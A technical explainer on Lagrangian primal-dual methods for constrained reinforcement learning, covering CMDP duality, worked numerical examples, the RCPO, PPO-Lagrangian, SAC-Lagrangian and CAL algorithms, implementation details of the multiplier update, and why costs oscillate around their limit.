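# Lagrangian primal-dual methods for constrained policy optimization

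## Constrained decision problems and the Lagrange multiplier

Lagrangian primal-dual methods are algorithms for training reinforcement learning agents under a constraint. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step and is trained to collect more of a numerical reward. In many tasks, a second quantity must also stay within bounds. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network controller that should carry as much traffic as possible while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. The methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train the agent on the difference. During training, they raise the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the agent breaks the limit and lower it while the agent has room to spare. "Primal" refers to the agent's behaviour and "dual"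 to the multiplier. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which covers motion planning for self-driving cars, calls these methods the most commonly used approach in constrained reinforcement learning.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues against the alternative of fixing the weight by hand. No simple relation links the weight to the trained agent's cost, so finding the right weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself. A designer can usually state a limit, such as "cross the unsafe bridge at most one time in a hundred", far more easily than an exchange rate between bridge crossings and reward.

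### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. Starting from a fixed distribution ρ over initial states, the policy's expected total reward and expected total cost are

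J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

and the problem is to maximise J_r(π) over all policies subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, J_r lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it without the policy breaking the constraint.

In much of the theoretical literature, the constraint is instead that a "utility" must be at least b. Setting cost to minus utility and d to −b converts this to the cost form, which all formulas here use.

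An example with one state and one step shows most of what these methods do. Action A gives reward 1 and cost 1, action B gives 0 for both, and the limit on expected cost is d = 0.4. A policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing A, so J_r = J_c = p. The best policy chooses A as often as the limit allows, which means p = 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.4.

That policy must randomise, because the only deterministic choices are p = 1, which breaks the limit, and p = 0, which earns nothing. A decision process without constraints always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Constraints remove both guarantees. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns reward but uses up cost allowance, and starting on the right earns some allowance back. If runs start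 on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy moves right with probability 2/3, but if they start there with probability 0.75, it moves right with probability 1/3. The best policy depends on where runs begin because the constraint applies to average cost, so allowance earned in runs that start on the right can be used in runs that start on the left.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

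L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian subtracts λ units of reward for every unit of cost and adds a constant, λd. The constant does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ the best policy is the one that maximises the total of r − λc. Finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an altered reward. Any standard algorithm can work on it, which is most of the practical appeal of the approach.

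The Lagrangian also encodes the original problem exactly. Fix a policy and let λ range over all non-negative numbers to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, a large enough λ pushes L down without bound. If the policy respects the limit, the smallest value is J_r(π), reached at λ = 0. So maximising over policies the minimum over λ is the constrained problem in another notation. The methods in this literature get their leverage from swapping the order: first find the best policy for each λ, then choose λ. The function

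D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

is the dual function, and λ*, the optimal multiplier, is a value of λ that minimises it.

Two facts about D require only that some policy meets the limit. First, for λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least the best reward that any such policy can earn, because the constraint term in the Lagrangian is nonnegative for a policy within the limit. Second, D is convex, because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, one per policy. The search for λ* is therefore a convex problem even when the search for a policy is not.

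In the one-state example L = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ. When λ is below 1 the coefficient on p is positive and the best choice is p = 1; when λ is above 1 it is p = 0. The dual function is therefore

D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ.

| λ | Best p for this λ | Cost of that policy | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | any | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

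D falls with slope −0.6 until λ = 1 and then rises with slope 0.4. The minimum is at λ* = 1, where D = 0.4, the reward of the best policy within the limit. The table also shows why weights are hard to pick by hand. A weight of 0.99 produces an agent that ignores the limit, while a weight of 1.01 produces one that never takes action A.

The value λ* = 1 is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit loosens. Write v(d) for the best reward attainable under limit d. In the example, v(d) = d up to d = 1, so loosening the limit by 0.1 within that range raises the best reward by 0.1. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that in general, tightening the limit by τ lowers the best reward by at least λ*τ, and loosening it by τ raises the best reward by at most λ*τ. Economists would call λ*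 a shadow price, meaning the most that each unit of extra allowance can add to the reward.

When the minimum of D equals the best reward within the limit, as it does here, the best policy π* and the multiplier λ* form a saddle point of L. This means that no other policy gives a higher L than π* when λ = λ*, and no other multiplier gives a lower L than λ* when the policy is π*. In the example, L is 0.4 for every p when λ = 1 and for every λ when p = 0.4, so both conditions hold with equality.

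A saddle point forces a relation known as complementary slackness, a standard part of the convex theory in Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*:

λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0.

L(π*, λ*) is at most D(λ*), which equals J_r(π*), so the term −λ*(J_c(π*) − d) cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, because π* respects the limit and λ* ≥ 0. The term is therefore zero, which means that either J_c(π*) = d or λ* = 0. If the example's limit is raised to 1.5, the agent can always choose A and stay below the limit. Raising the limit further would not increase the reward, so λ* = 0.

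### Strict feasibility and the size of λ*

An algorithm that adjusts λ step by step needs some idea of how far λ may have to go. The usual assumption is strict feasibility, or the Slater condition: some policy π̄ meets the limit with a margin ξ > 0, so that J_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. Ding and colleagues call it mild in practice, because a designer often knows a safe if unambitious policy in advance. It gives the bound

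0 ≤ λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ.

At the safe policy π̄ and multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian is at least J_r(π̄) + ξλ*. It cannot exceed D(λ*), which equals J_r(π*) when there is no duality gap. Rearranging gives the bound. The multiplier λ* can therefore be large only if the safe policy gives up a lot of reward or has very little margin.

Always choosing B in the example has reward 0 and margin 0.4, so the bound is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which in this case equals λ*. In a real task, nobody knows J_r(π*) beforehand. If rewards are between 0 and 1, we can instead use the cruder bound 1/((1−γ)ξ), which is 2.5 here (with γ = 0). Ding and colleagues' algorithm restricts λ to the interval from 0 to twice this bound. The crude bound can be very loose. With d = 0.01 it would be 100, although λ* would still be 1.

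With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the same argument bounds their sum. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes the result that if total rewards are scaled to at most 1 and some policy meets every constraint with the same margin, the optimal multipliers sum to at most one divided by that margin.

Setting d = 0 in the example shows what goes wrong without the margin. Only p = 0 is allowed, and no policy has a cost below the limit. The dual function becomes max(1 − λ, 0), which is minimized by every λ ≥ 1. Its minimum still equals the best allowed reward, zero, but an algorithm could increase λ forever without leaving the set of minimizers. Equality constraints always have this problem. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) points out that an equality can be written as a pair of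 inequalities, but no policy can satisfy both strictly. The two optimal values still match, but the usual guarantee of a finite multiplier does not apply.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of D and the best reward within the limit. The gap is zero for convex problems that satisfy the Slater condition, by a classical theorem. Policy optimization is not convex, at least in the variables that training adjusts, so the theorem does not apply directly.

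The set of policy parameters that satisfy a cost limit need not be convex, as an example with two rooms shows. An agent in the first room goes on to the second with probability p1 and otherwise stops. In the second room, it takes a shortcut with cost 1 with probability p2. Without discounting, the expected cost is J_c = p1 × p2. The policy (1, 0) never takes the shortcut and the policy (0, 1) never reaches the second room, so both have zero cost. Their midpoint, (½, ½), has cost ¼. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows both policies but not their midpoint. Ding and colleagues prove the same result with a different example, in which the reward is also not concave.

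The way out is to describe a policy by what it does rather than by its parameters. The occupancy measure ν(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the agent finds itself in state s taking action a:

ν(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Total reward is then a plain weighted sum, (1−γ)J_r = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise for cost. Both are linear in ν. The set of possible occupancy measures is simple too. Apart from being non-negative, ν only has to balance its flows, meaning that the visits to each state s′ must match the arrivals there:

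Σ_a ν(s′, a) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) Pr(s′ | s, a).

Any ν that passes this test comes from a policy, given by π(a|s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_a′ ν(s, a′) wherever the agent visits s. The constrained problem is now a linear programme with one variable per state-action pair.

In the two-room example, averaging the occupancy measures instead of the parameters gives the second room half as many visits as under the first policy. All of these visits come from that policy, and none involves the shortcut. The resulting policy is (½, 0), and its cost is zero, the average of the two costs.

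This linear view long predates deep reinforcement learning. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* established it for discounted problems with countably many states and actions, showing that it is enough to consider policies that depend only on the current state and that a linear programme can find them. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) then developed the Lagrangian approach and the dual linear programme, with no gap between the two programmes under suitable conditions. With finitely many states, this result follows easily because strong duality (a zero gap) holds for any feasible linear programme, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes.

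Paternain and colleagues extended the result to continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and strict feasibility. Their proof uses v(d), the best reward achievable under cost limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of some policy, whose cost is at most the average of the two limits and whose reward is the average of the two rewards. So v at the middle limit is at least the average of v at the two ends, which means v is concave. It therefore lies below a straight line touching it at d, and strict feasibility keeps that line from being vertical. The line's slope is λ*, and the duality gap is zero because such a line exists.

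The argument depends on allowing every policy, including random ones. If the one-state example is restricted to p = 0 and p = 1, the dual function does not change, because for each λ one of these two was already a best choice. Its minimum is still 0.4, but the best allowed reward falls to 0, so the gap is 0.4. Szepesvári also notes in his post that even checking whether some deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, whereas the problem with random policies allowed reduces to linear programming.

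Neural network policies fall somewhere in between. Suppose a network can imitate any policy to within a total difference of ε in action probabilities in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss in the dual optimum is then at most (B_r + λ_ε B_c) × ε/(1−γ), where B_r and B_c bound the size of single-step reward and cost and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. At γ = 0.99 the last factor is 100ε, so the bound guarantees a near-zero gap only if the network imitates policies very closely. They acknowledge that many networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, sometimes with a variance, and so cannot imitate arbitrary policies.

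The experiment uses a grid world with two bridges, where the agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. The gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced that algorithm. Merging grid cells so that the policy could no longer tell them apart increased the gap, and with very coarse cells the agent could not learn the task.

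The result also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies problems where the policy must do well under the worst transition probabilities in some range, and constructs an example with a duality gap above zero. The linear argument does not apply there, because the worst case can change with the policy. When the range in that example shrinks to a single point, the gap returns to zero.

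A zero gap means only that the optimal primal and dual values are equal. It does not support the inference in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) that training with an adaptive multiplier converges to the optimal policy given enough data. In the example, λ* = 1 gives the right value, 0.4, but every p has the same Lagrangian value at that multiplier, including those that break the limit.

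### The basic loop

The linear programme that solves the problem has a variable for every state-action pair and needs the transition probabilities. A robot with camera input has too many states for this, and its transition probabilities are unknown. Policy search instead adjusts the parameters θ of a policy by gradient steps, using sampled experience in place of known probabilities.

The slope of the dual function D can be used to update λ. Near a given λ, D follows the straight line for the best policy there, so its slope is d − J_c of that policy. In the table, the slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 on the left and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 on the right. Gradient descent on D therefore raises λ in proportion to the violation J_c − d. This requires only a measurement of cost, not a derivative of the environment. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*,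 measure the cost by averaging it over a number of steps under the current policy, which makes the update stochastic gradient descent on the dual function.

Done strictly, this requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem before each change to λ. That scheme is dual descent. Primal-dual methods take one step on the policy instead, and then one on the multiplier:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇_θ L(π_θ, λ)

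λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_c(π_θ) − d))

Here η_θ and η_λ are the two step sizes, and the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier λ from becoming negative, which would reward violating the constraint. Ding and colleagues trace the idea of updating both variables together to 1958 work by Arrow.

The first line needs the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises L fastest. It rests on the advantage A_r(s, a), which is how much more total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s than from acting as the policy usually does there. The cost has an advantage A_c of its own, and the two combine with the same price:

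∇_θ L = 1/(1−γ) × E[ (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ],

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy visits, with discounting. An action that beats the policy's average after paying for its cost becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

In the one-state example, set p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the standard way to turn any real number into a probability. The gradient is then (1 − λ)p(1 − p). Start at θ = 0, so p = 0.5, with λ = 0, η_θ = 1 and η_λ = 0.5. The first policy step raises p to 0.56, which puts the cost 0.16 over the limit, and λ rises to 0.08. After the second round, p is 0.62 and λ is 0.19. The policy was already over the limit at the start, and p will keep rising until λ passes 1, because the gradient has the same sign as 1 − λ. This delay starts the oscillation seen in these methods.

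## How deep reinforcement learning algorithms update the policy and the multiplier

The basic loop assumes exact values for the policy's expected cost and for each action's advantage. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate both from experience while the policy and the multiplier keep changing. The main algorithms differ in where those estimates come from and how quickly they adjust to those changes.

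### From lookup tables to penalised rewards

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) proposed the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the future reward from each state. Borkar's critic was a lookup table with one entry per state, and both the objective and the constraint were long-run averages per time step. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision* (Bhatnagar, 2010) used discounted totals instead of averages and replaced the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters than there are states.

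Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, write out the long-run average version in full. After each time step, which takes the agent from state s to s′ with reward r and cost c, the algorithm computes a prediction error

δ = r − λ(c − d) − L + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic and L is a running average of the penalised reward. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. The algorithm corrects V in the direction of δ and makes the chosen action more likely if δ is positive, or less likely if it is negative. It also keeps a running average U of the cost, adds η_λ(U − d) to λ, and confines λ to the range from 0 to a large constant M.

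The critic and the running averages have the largest step sizes, the policy has a smaller one, and λ has the smallest. The policy therefore hardly changes while the critic learns the policy's value, and λ hardly changes while the policy adapts. Convergence proofs rely on this separation of speeds. Borkar's analysis also uses the envelope theorem from economics, which justifies using d − J_c as the slope of the dual function even though the best policy changes with λ.

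*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the same kind of multiplier update to limits on the risk of rare bad outcomes, such as the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) then combined the update with deep actor-critic methods. Its algorithm, RCPO, trains an ordinary actor-critic on the penalised reward r − λc, and a single critic learns the combined value V_r − λV_c.

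RCPO was designed for constraints that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic learns through a recursion in which the value of a state is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A robot's average torque over an episode, which a constraint might limit, need not obey such a recursion. RCPO therefore updates the policy using the discounted sum of c, and updates λ using the actual constraint, measured on finished episodes. Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted sum also satisfies the actual constraint. This condition is plausible for torque, because a robot that applies none minimises both the discounted sum and the average. The guarantee covers only the constraint, so the policy's reward may be well below the best possible.

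"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, RCPO, on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%, and compared it with agents that used fixed penalty weights. A weight of 0.1 worked well for the Ant robot, but it cut HalfCheetah's reward from about 2,990 to roughly zero and left Swimmer over the limit at 33%. RCPO earned 1,547 on HalfCheetah with 26.7% torque and met the limit on Swimmer. Three of its six final policies were slightly over 25%, and on Walker2d the fixed weight of 0.1 gave more reward with less torque than RCPO did. The multiplier's step size in these runs was 1/600 of the policy's.

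### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, is a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It is on-policy, meaning that it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, takes several gradient steps on that batch, and then discards it. The policy drifts away from the one that collected the data during these steps, so the advantage estimates become less reliable. PPO limits the drift by tracking the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. Its objective for each sampled action is

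min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where A is the action's advantage and ε is about 0.2, the value in the lecture notes *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) Demo*. A good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one earns none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, includes PPO with an adaptive Lagrangian penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) among its baselines for Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, released in November 2019. One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows, with numbers from the one-state example (p = 0.5, λ = 0.5, η_λ = 0.5 and d = 0.4).

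1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs. Suppose 6 episodes out of 10 choose action A.
2. Average the cost per episode. This gives an estimate of J_c, here 0.6, although the true value is 0.5.
3. Update the multiplier: λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6.
4. Fit two critics to the batch, one for future reward and one for future cost. With a single state each critic is a single number. Suppose both equal 0.5, the true value.
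5. Combine the two advantages of each sampled action into (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). For action A this is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/1.6 = 0.125, and for action B it is −0.125.
6. Take several clipped gradient steps on the policy. The probability p rises until it reaches 0.6. At that point A's ratio is 1.2 and B's is 0.8, so the gradient vanishes.

The policy ends the iteration further over the limit than it began, because λ is still below 1. The code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also updates λ before the policy, so each policy step uses the new λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses the same order.

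RCPO's single critic works when λ changes slowly. When λ jumps from λ₁ to λ₂, the correct value of every state immediately changes by −(λ₂ − λ₁)V_c, but a single critic has to learn the change from new data. In the one-state example, a critic trained at λ = 0.6 learns the value 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. If λ then jumps to 2, the correct value becomes −0.5. Compared with the outdated value of 0.2, action A appears 1.2 worse than average and action B 0.2 worse, although B is actually 0.5 better. The error is the same for both actions, so in a one-step problem it only adds noise. In longer episodes, the critic's predictions also replace rewards the agent has not yet collected, so outdated predictions bias the policy gradient. Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for this reason. Neither V_r nor V_c depends on λ, so the algorithm can recombine them as soon as λ changes.

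The factor 1/(1 + λ) is positive, so multiplying the objective by it does not change the best policy for a given λ. The policy gradient becomes a weighted average of the reward gradient, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the negative cost gradient, with weight λ/(1 + λ). A weighted average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two, so the gradient stays bounded however large λ becomes. In the example at p = 0.5, the combined advantage of action A at λ = 10 and λ = 100 is −4.5 and −49.5 without the factor, and −0.41 and −0.49 with it.

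The factor 1/(1 + λ) is still useful with PPO's clipping. Clipping removes the gradient only after a probability ratio has left the permitted range, so one oversized step can carry the policy far beyond it. However, the factor slows reward learning when λ is high. At λ = 9, the reward gradient has a tenth of its original weight.

### SAC-Lagrangian and the cost estimate that drives λ

PPO discards data, which is a drawback when experience is slow or dangerous to collect. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018, is off-policy. It stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, including transitions from much older policies. Its critics estimate Q(s, a), the expected discounted total after taking action a in state s. A bonus for choosing actions randomly keeps the agent exploring.

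The Lagrangian version adds a cost critic. For states drawn from the buffer, it adjusts the policy towards actions with a high value of

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a),

plus the randomness bonus. To train the cost critic it compares Q_c(s, a) with c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. Old data can therefore still teach the critic about the new policy.

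The update of λ needs an estimate of J_c. PPO-Lagrangian and the multiplier code in OmniSafe use the measured cost of recent episodes. Another option is the cost critic's average over a batch of replayed data, which is available at every gradient step without waiting for an episode to end. But the replayed states come partly from old policies, and if the actions in the average do too, the update can adjust λ for behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

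Updating λ from measured costs instead of the cost critic's estimates can compensate for errors in the critic. Suppose the critic in the one-state example estimates the cost of action A as 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty for A is then 0.5λ against a reward of 1, so policy updates favour A until λ reaches 2. With measured costs, λ keeps rising while p, the probability of A, is above 0.4, and the balance point is λ = 2 with p = 0.4. With the critic's estimates, λ stops rising when 0.5p = 0.4, which gives p = 0.8 and a true cost of twice the limit.

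### Why cost critics err low, and a conservative correction

When λ is positive, the critic is likely to underestimate cost, because policy updates favor actions with low estimated costs, and these tend to be actions whose estimates are too low by chance. If two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate is 0.8 three times in four and 1.2 otherwise, so it averages 0.9. The critic is then trained on its own low estimates of later states, so the errors add up. At γ = 0.99, underestimating cost by 0.1 at every step lowers the estimated total by about 10.

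Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why underestimating the cost does more damage than a similar error in the reward critic. A reward critic is useful as long as it ranks actions correctly. The multiplier update, however, compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 0.45, the critic estimates 0.35 and the limit lies between them, λ falls when it should rise. The policy then moves towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and λ is too low to penalize that cost enough. Wu and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian's cost estimates with the discounted cost over 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also attributes the frequent violations of off-policy Lagrangian methods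 to this bias.

Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Both the policy update and the multiplier update then use

mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The critics' estimates differ most where data are scarce, so adding k standard deviations to their mean raises the estimated cost most for unfamiliar actions. If four critics put the cost at 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.036. With k = 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.37, which is below a limit of 0.4, so λ falls. With k = 2, it is 0.42, so λ rises.

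The method cannot correct an error that all the critics share. On PointButton2, a Safety Gym task where costs are rare, the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from so few costs.

A high cost estimate also rules out some policies that are within the limit. CAL reduces this problem by adding a quadratic penalty with coefficient σ, which in the policy update replaces λ with max(0, λ + σ(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the conservative cost estimate. The effective multiplier then responds immediately to a violation. According to Wu and colleagues, the steadier policy gathers more data around its own behaviour, so the critics' estimates converge there and the conservative estimate falls towards the true cost. In their measurements on two tasks, the differences between the critics' estimates shrank towards zero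 while the overestimate faded, which fits this explanation.

The ablations, in which they changed one component at a time, support the need for both parts.

| Setting | Lower values | Higher values |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism k | At k = 0, many more violations; final policies over the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1 | Lower cost, but less reward if k is too high |
| Penalty coefficient σ | At σ = 0, severe oscillations that harm both reward and constraint satisfaction | Fewer oscillations, slower reward improvement |
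| Number of cost critics | Somewhat higher cost | Somewhat lower cost, with more benefit on the harder CarButton2 |

CAL also takes about 20 gradient steps per environment step on most tasks, far more than the other off-policy methods do by default, so part of its advantage might have come from extra training. Wu and colleagues checked this on two tasks by running all methods with 1, 10 and 20 gradient steps per environment step. With more steps, the other off-policy methods earned more reward but did not satisfy the constraint any better. CAL still needed some tuning, with σ set to 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

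CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, where the policy set bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on spending, and could be updated only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method and missed the target return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the other method. CAL's better results are encouraging, but a violation rate of 17% is still far from reliable compliance.

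### Coding choices that change the multiplier's behaviour

Two implementations of "the Lagrangian version of PPO" can respond quite differently to the same violation, partly because they may cap λ differently. RCPO restricts λ to between 0 and λ_max, and OmniSafe offers an optional cap. A cap stops λ from growing indefinitely when no policy can satisfy the constraint, or when the agent has not yet found one that does. But if the cap is below λ*, the method cannot enforce the constraint. With a cap of 0.9 in the one-state example, the policy goes to p = 1 and stays there. OmniSafe's controller-based multiplier has an option that restricts λ to between 0 and 1. That range suits the weight λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1, but under the objective J_r − λ(J_c − d) it would prevent the method from enforcing the constraint in any problem with λ* above 1.

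Programs also differ in how they keep λ non-negative. OmniSafe stores λ itself and resets it to zero if an update makes it negative. An alternative is the softplus function, λ = log(1 + e^x), which is positive for every real x, so the program can adjust x freely. A gradient step on x changes λ by approximately

η_λ(J_c − d)(1 − e^(−λ))².

When λ is large, the last factor is close to 1 and the two methods behave alike. When λ is near zero, the softplus update is much smaller. At λ = 0.01, with η_λ = 0.1 and a violation of 0.5, the direct update raises λ by 0.05, while the softplus update raises it by about 0.000005. A softplus multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period therefore reacts very slowly when the policy becomes unsafe.

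The choice of optimizer also affects how fast the multiplier grows. SafePO, another library, updates its multiplier with the Adam optimizer to make the changes smooth, according to its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*. FSRL's multiplier update reduces to plain gradient steps when its additional control terms are zero. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size, so under a steady violation λ rises by about η_λ per update, whether the cost is 0.1 or 10 over the limit. With η_λ = 0.01, λ takes about 100 updates to rise from 0 to 1.

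Adam's running average of past gradients also delays λ's response to a change in cost. Suppose the cost has long been a fixed distance below the limit, with λ at zero, and then jumps to the same distance above it. With Adam's usual setting, which keeps 90% of the old average at each update, λ doesn't start to rise until the seventh update, whereas a plain gradient step would raise it on the first.

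Finally, the multiplier λ and the cost critic often use different measures of cost. Stooke and colleagues constrain the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, since Safety Gym episodes end after 1,000 steps. This makes the limit easy to interpret, as a limit of 25 means 25 units of cost per episode. The cost critic normally discounts future costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost that arrives 300 steps after an action has 5% of its full weight in that action's value, but the update to λ counts it in full. Delayed costs can therefore raise λ even when the policy update barely links them to the actions that caused them.

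A method that updates λ with a discounted critic, as CAL does, avoids this mismatch, but its cost limit must be converted to the discounted scale. If 25 units of cost are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted total from the start of the episode is about 2.5. An unconverted limit of 25 would therefore allow roughly 250 units of cost per episode.

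## Why the multiplier oscillates and the cost overshoots its limit

With Lagrangian methods, the cost often swings above and below its limit during training instead of settling there. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillating costs, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments where they tried the plain multiplier update. *SGPC* (2026) describes the typical pattern: λ falls once the policy is within the limit, reward then dominates the objective, and the policy moves back over the limit. Noise and inaccurate critics make the swings worse, but they would occur even with exact costs and gradients because they follow from the two update rules.

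### The oscillator hidden in the updates

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the swings in 1988 by treating the two updates as the motion of a physical system. Let g = J_c − d be the violation, let a dot denote the rate of change over training, and measure time so that the policy's step size is 1. The updates become

θ̇ = ∇J_r − λ∇J_c and λ̇ = αg,

where α = η_λ/η_θ. Differentiating the first equation brings in λ̇, and the second equation says that λ̇ equals αg. The result is

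θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇J_c = 0, with A = −∇²J_r + λ∇²J_c.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. It leaves out the rule that λ cannot be negative, so it applies while λ is positive. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the cost back towards the limit in proportion to the violation. The middle term is the friction, and the damping matrix A sets its strength. A is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of −J_r, the objective with its sign flipped for minimisation, plus λ times the curvature of the cost.

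Platt and Barr track the energy of the system, ½|θ̇|² + ½αg², which changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, the energy falls whenever the parameters move, so the policy eventually comes to rest with g = 0, provided that the parameters and λ stay bounded. The method always converges this way when the objective is a bowl-shaped quadratic and the constraints are linear. Platt and Barr also tried a linear objective, in a task of recovering a permutation matrix from a noisy signal, and the method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on constraint violations.

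Constrained decision problems resemble the linear case. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so in those variables A is zero.

### Cycling in the one-state example

The one-state example has no damping either, if p itself is the policy parameter. Its Lagrangian, p − λ(p − 0.4), has no second derivative in p. Ignoring the bounds on p and λ, one round of updates is

p ← p + η_θ(1 − λ), λ ← λ + η_λ(p − 0.4).

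The pair (p, λ) then circles the solution (0.4, 1) without damping, advancing by about √(η_θη_λ) radians per update. With both step sizes at 0.1, a full cycle takes 2π/0.1, or about 63 updates. The table shows one cycle that starts with p slightly too high. Alternating updates use the new p to change λ, while simultaneous updates compute both changes from the old values.

| Update | p, alternating | λ, alternating | p, simultaneous | λ, simultaneous |
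|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 31 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| 47 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

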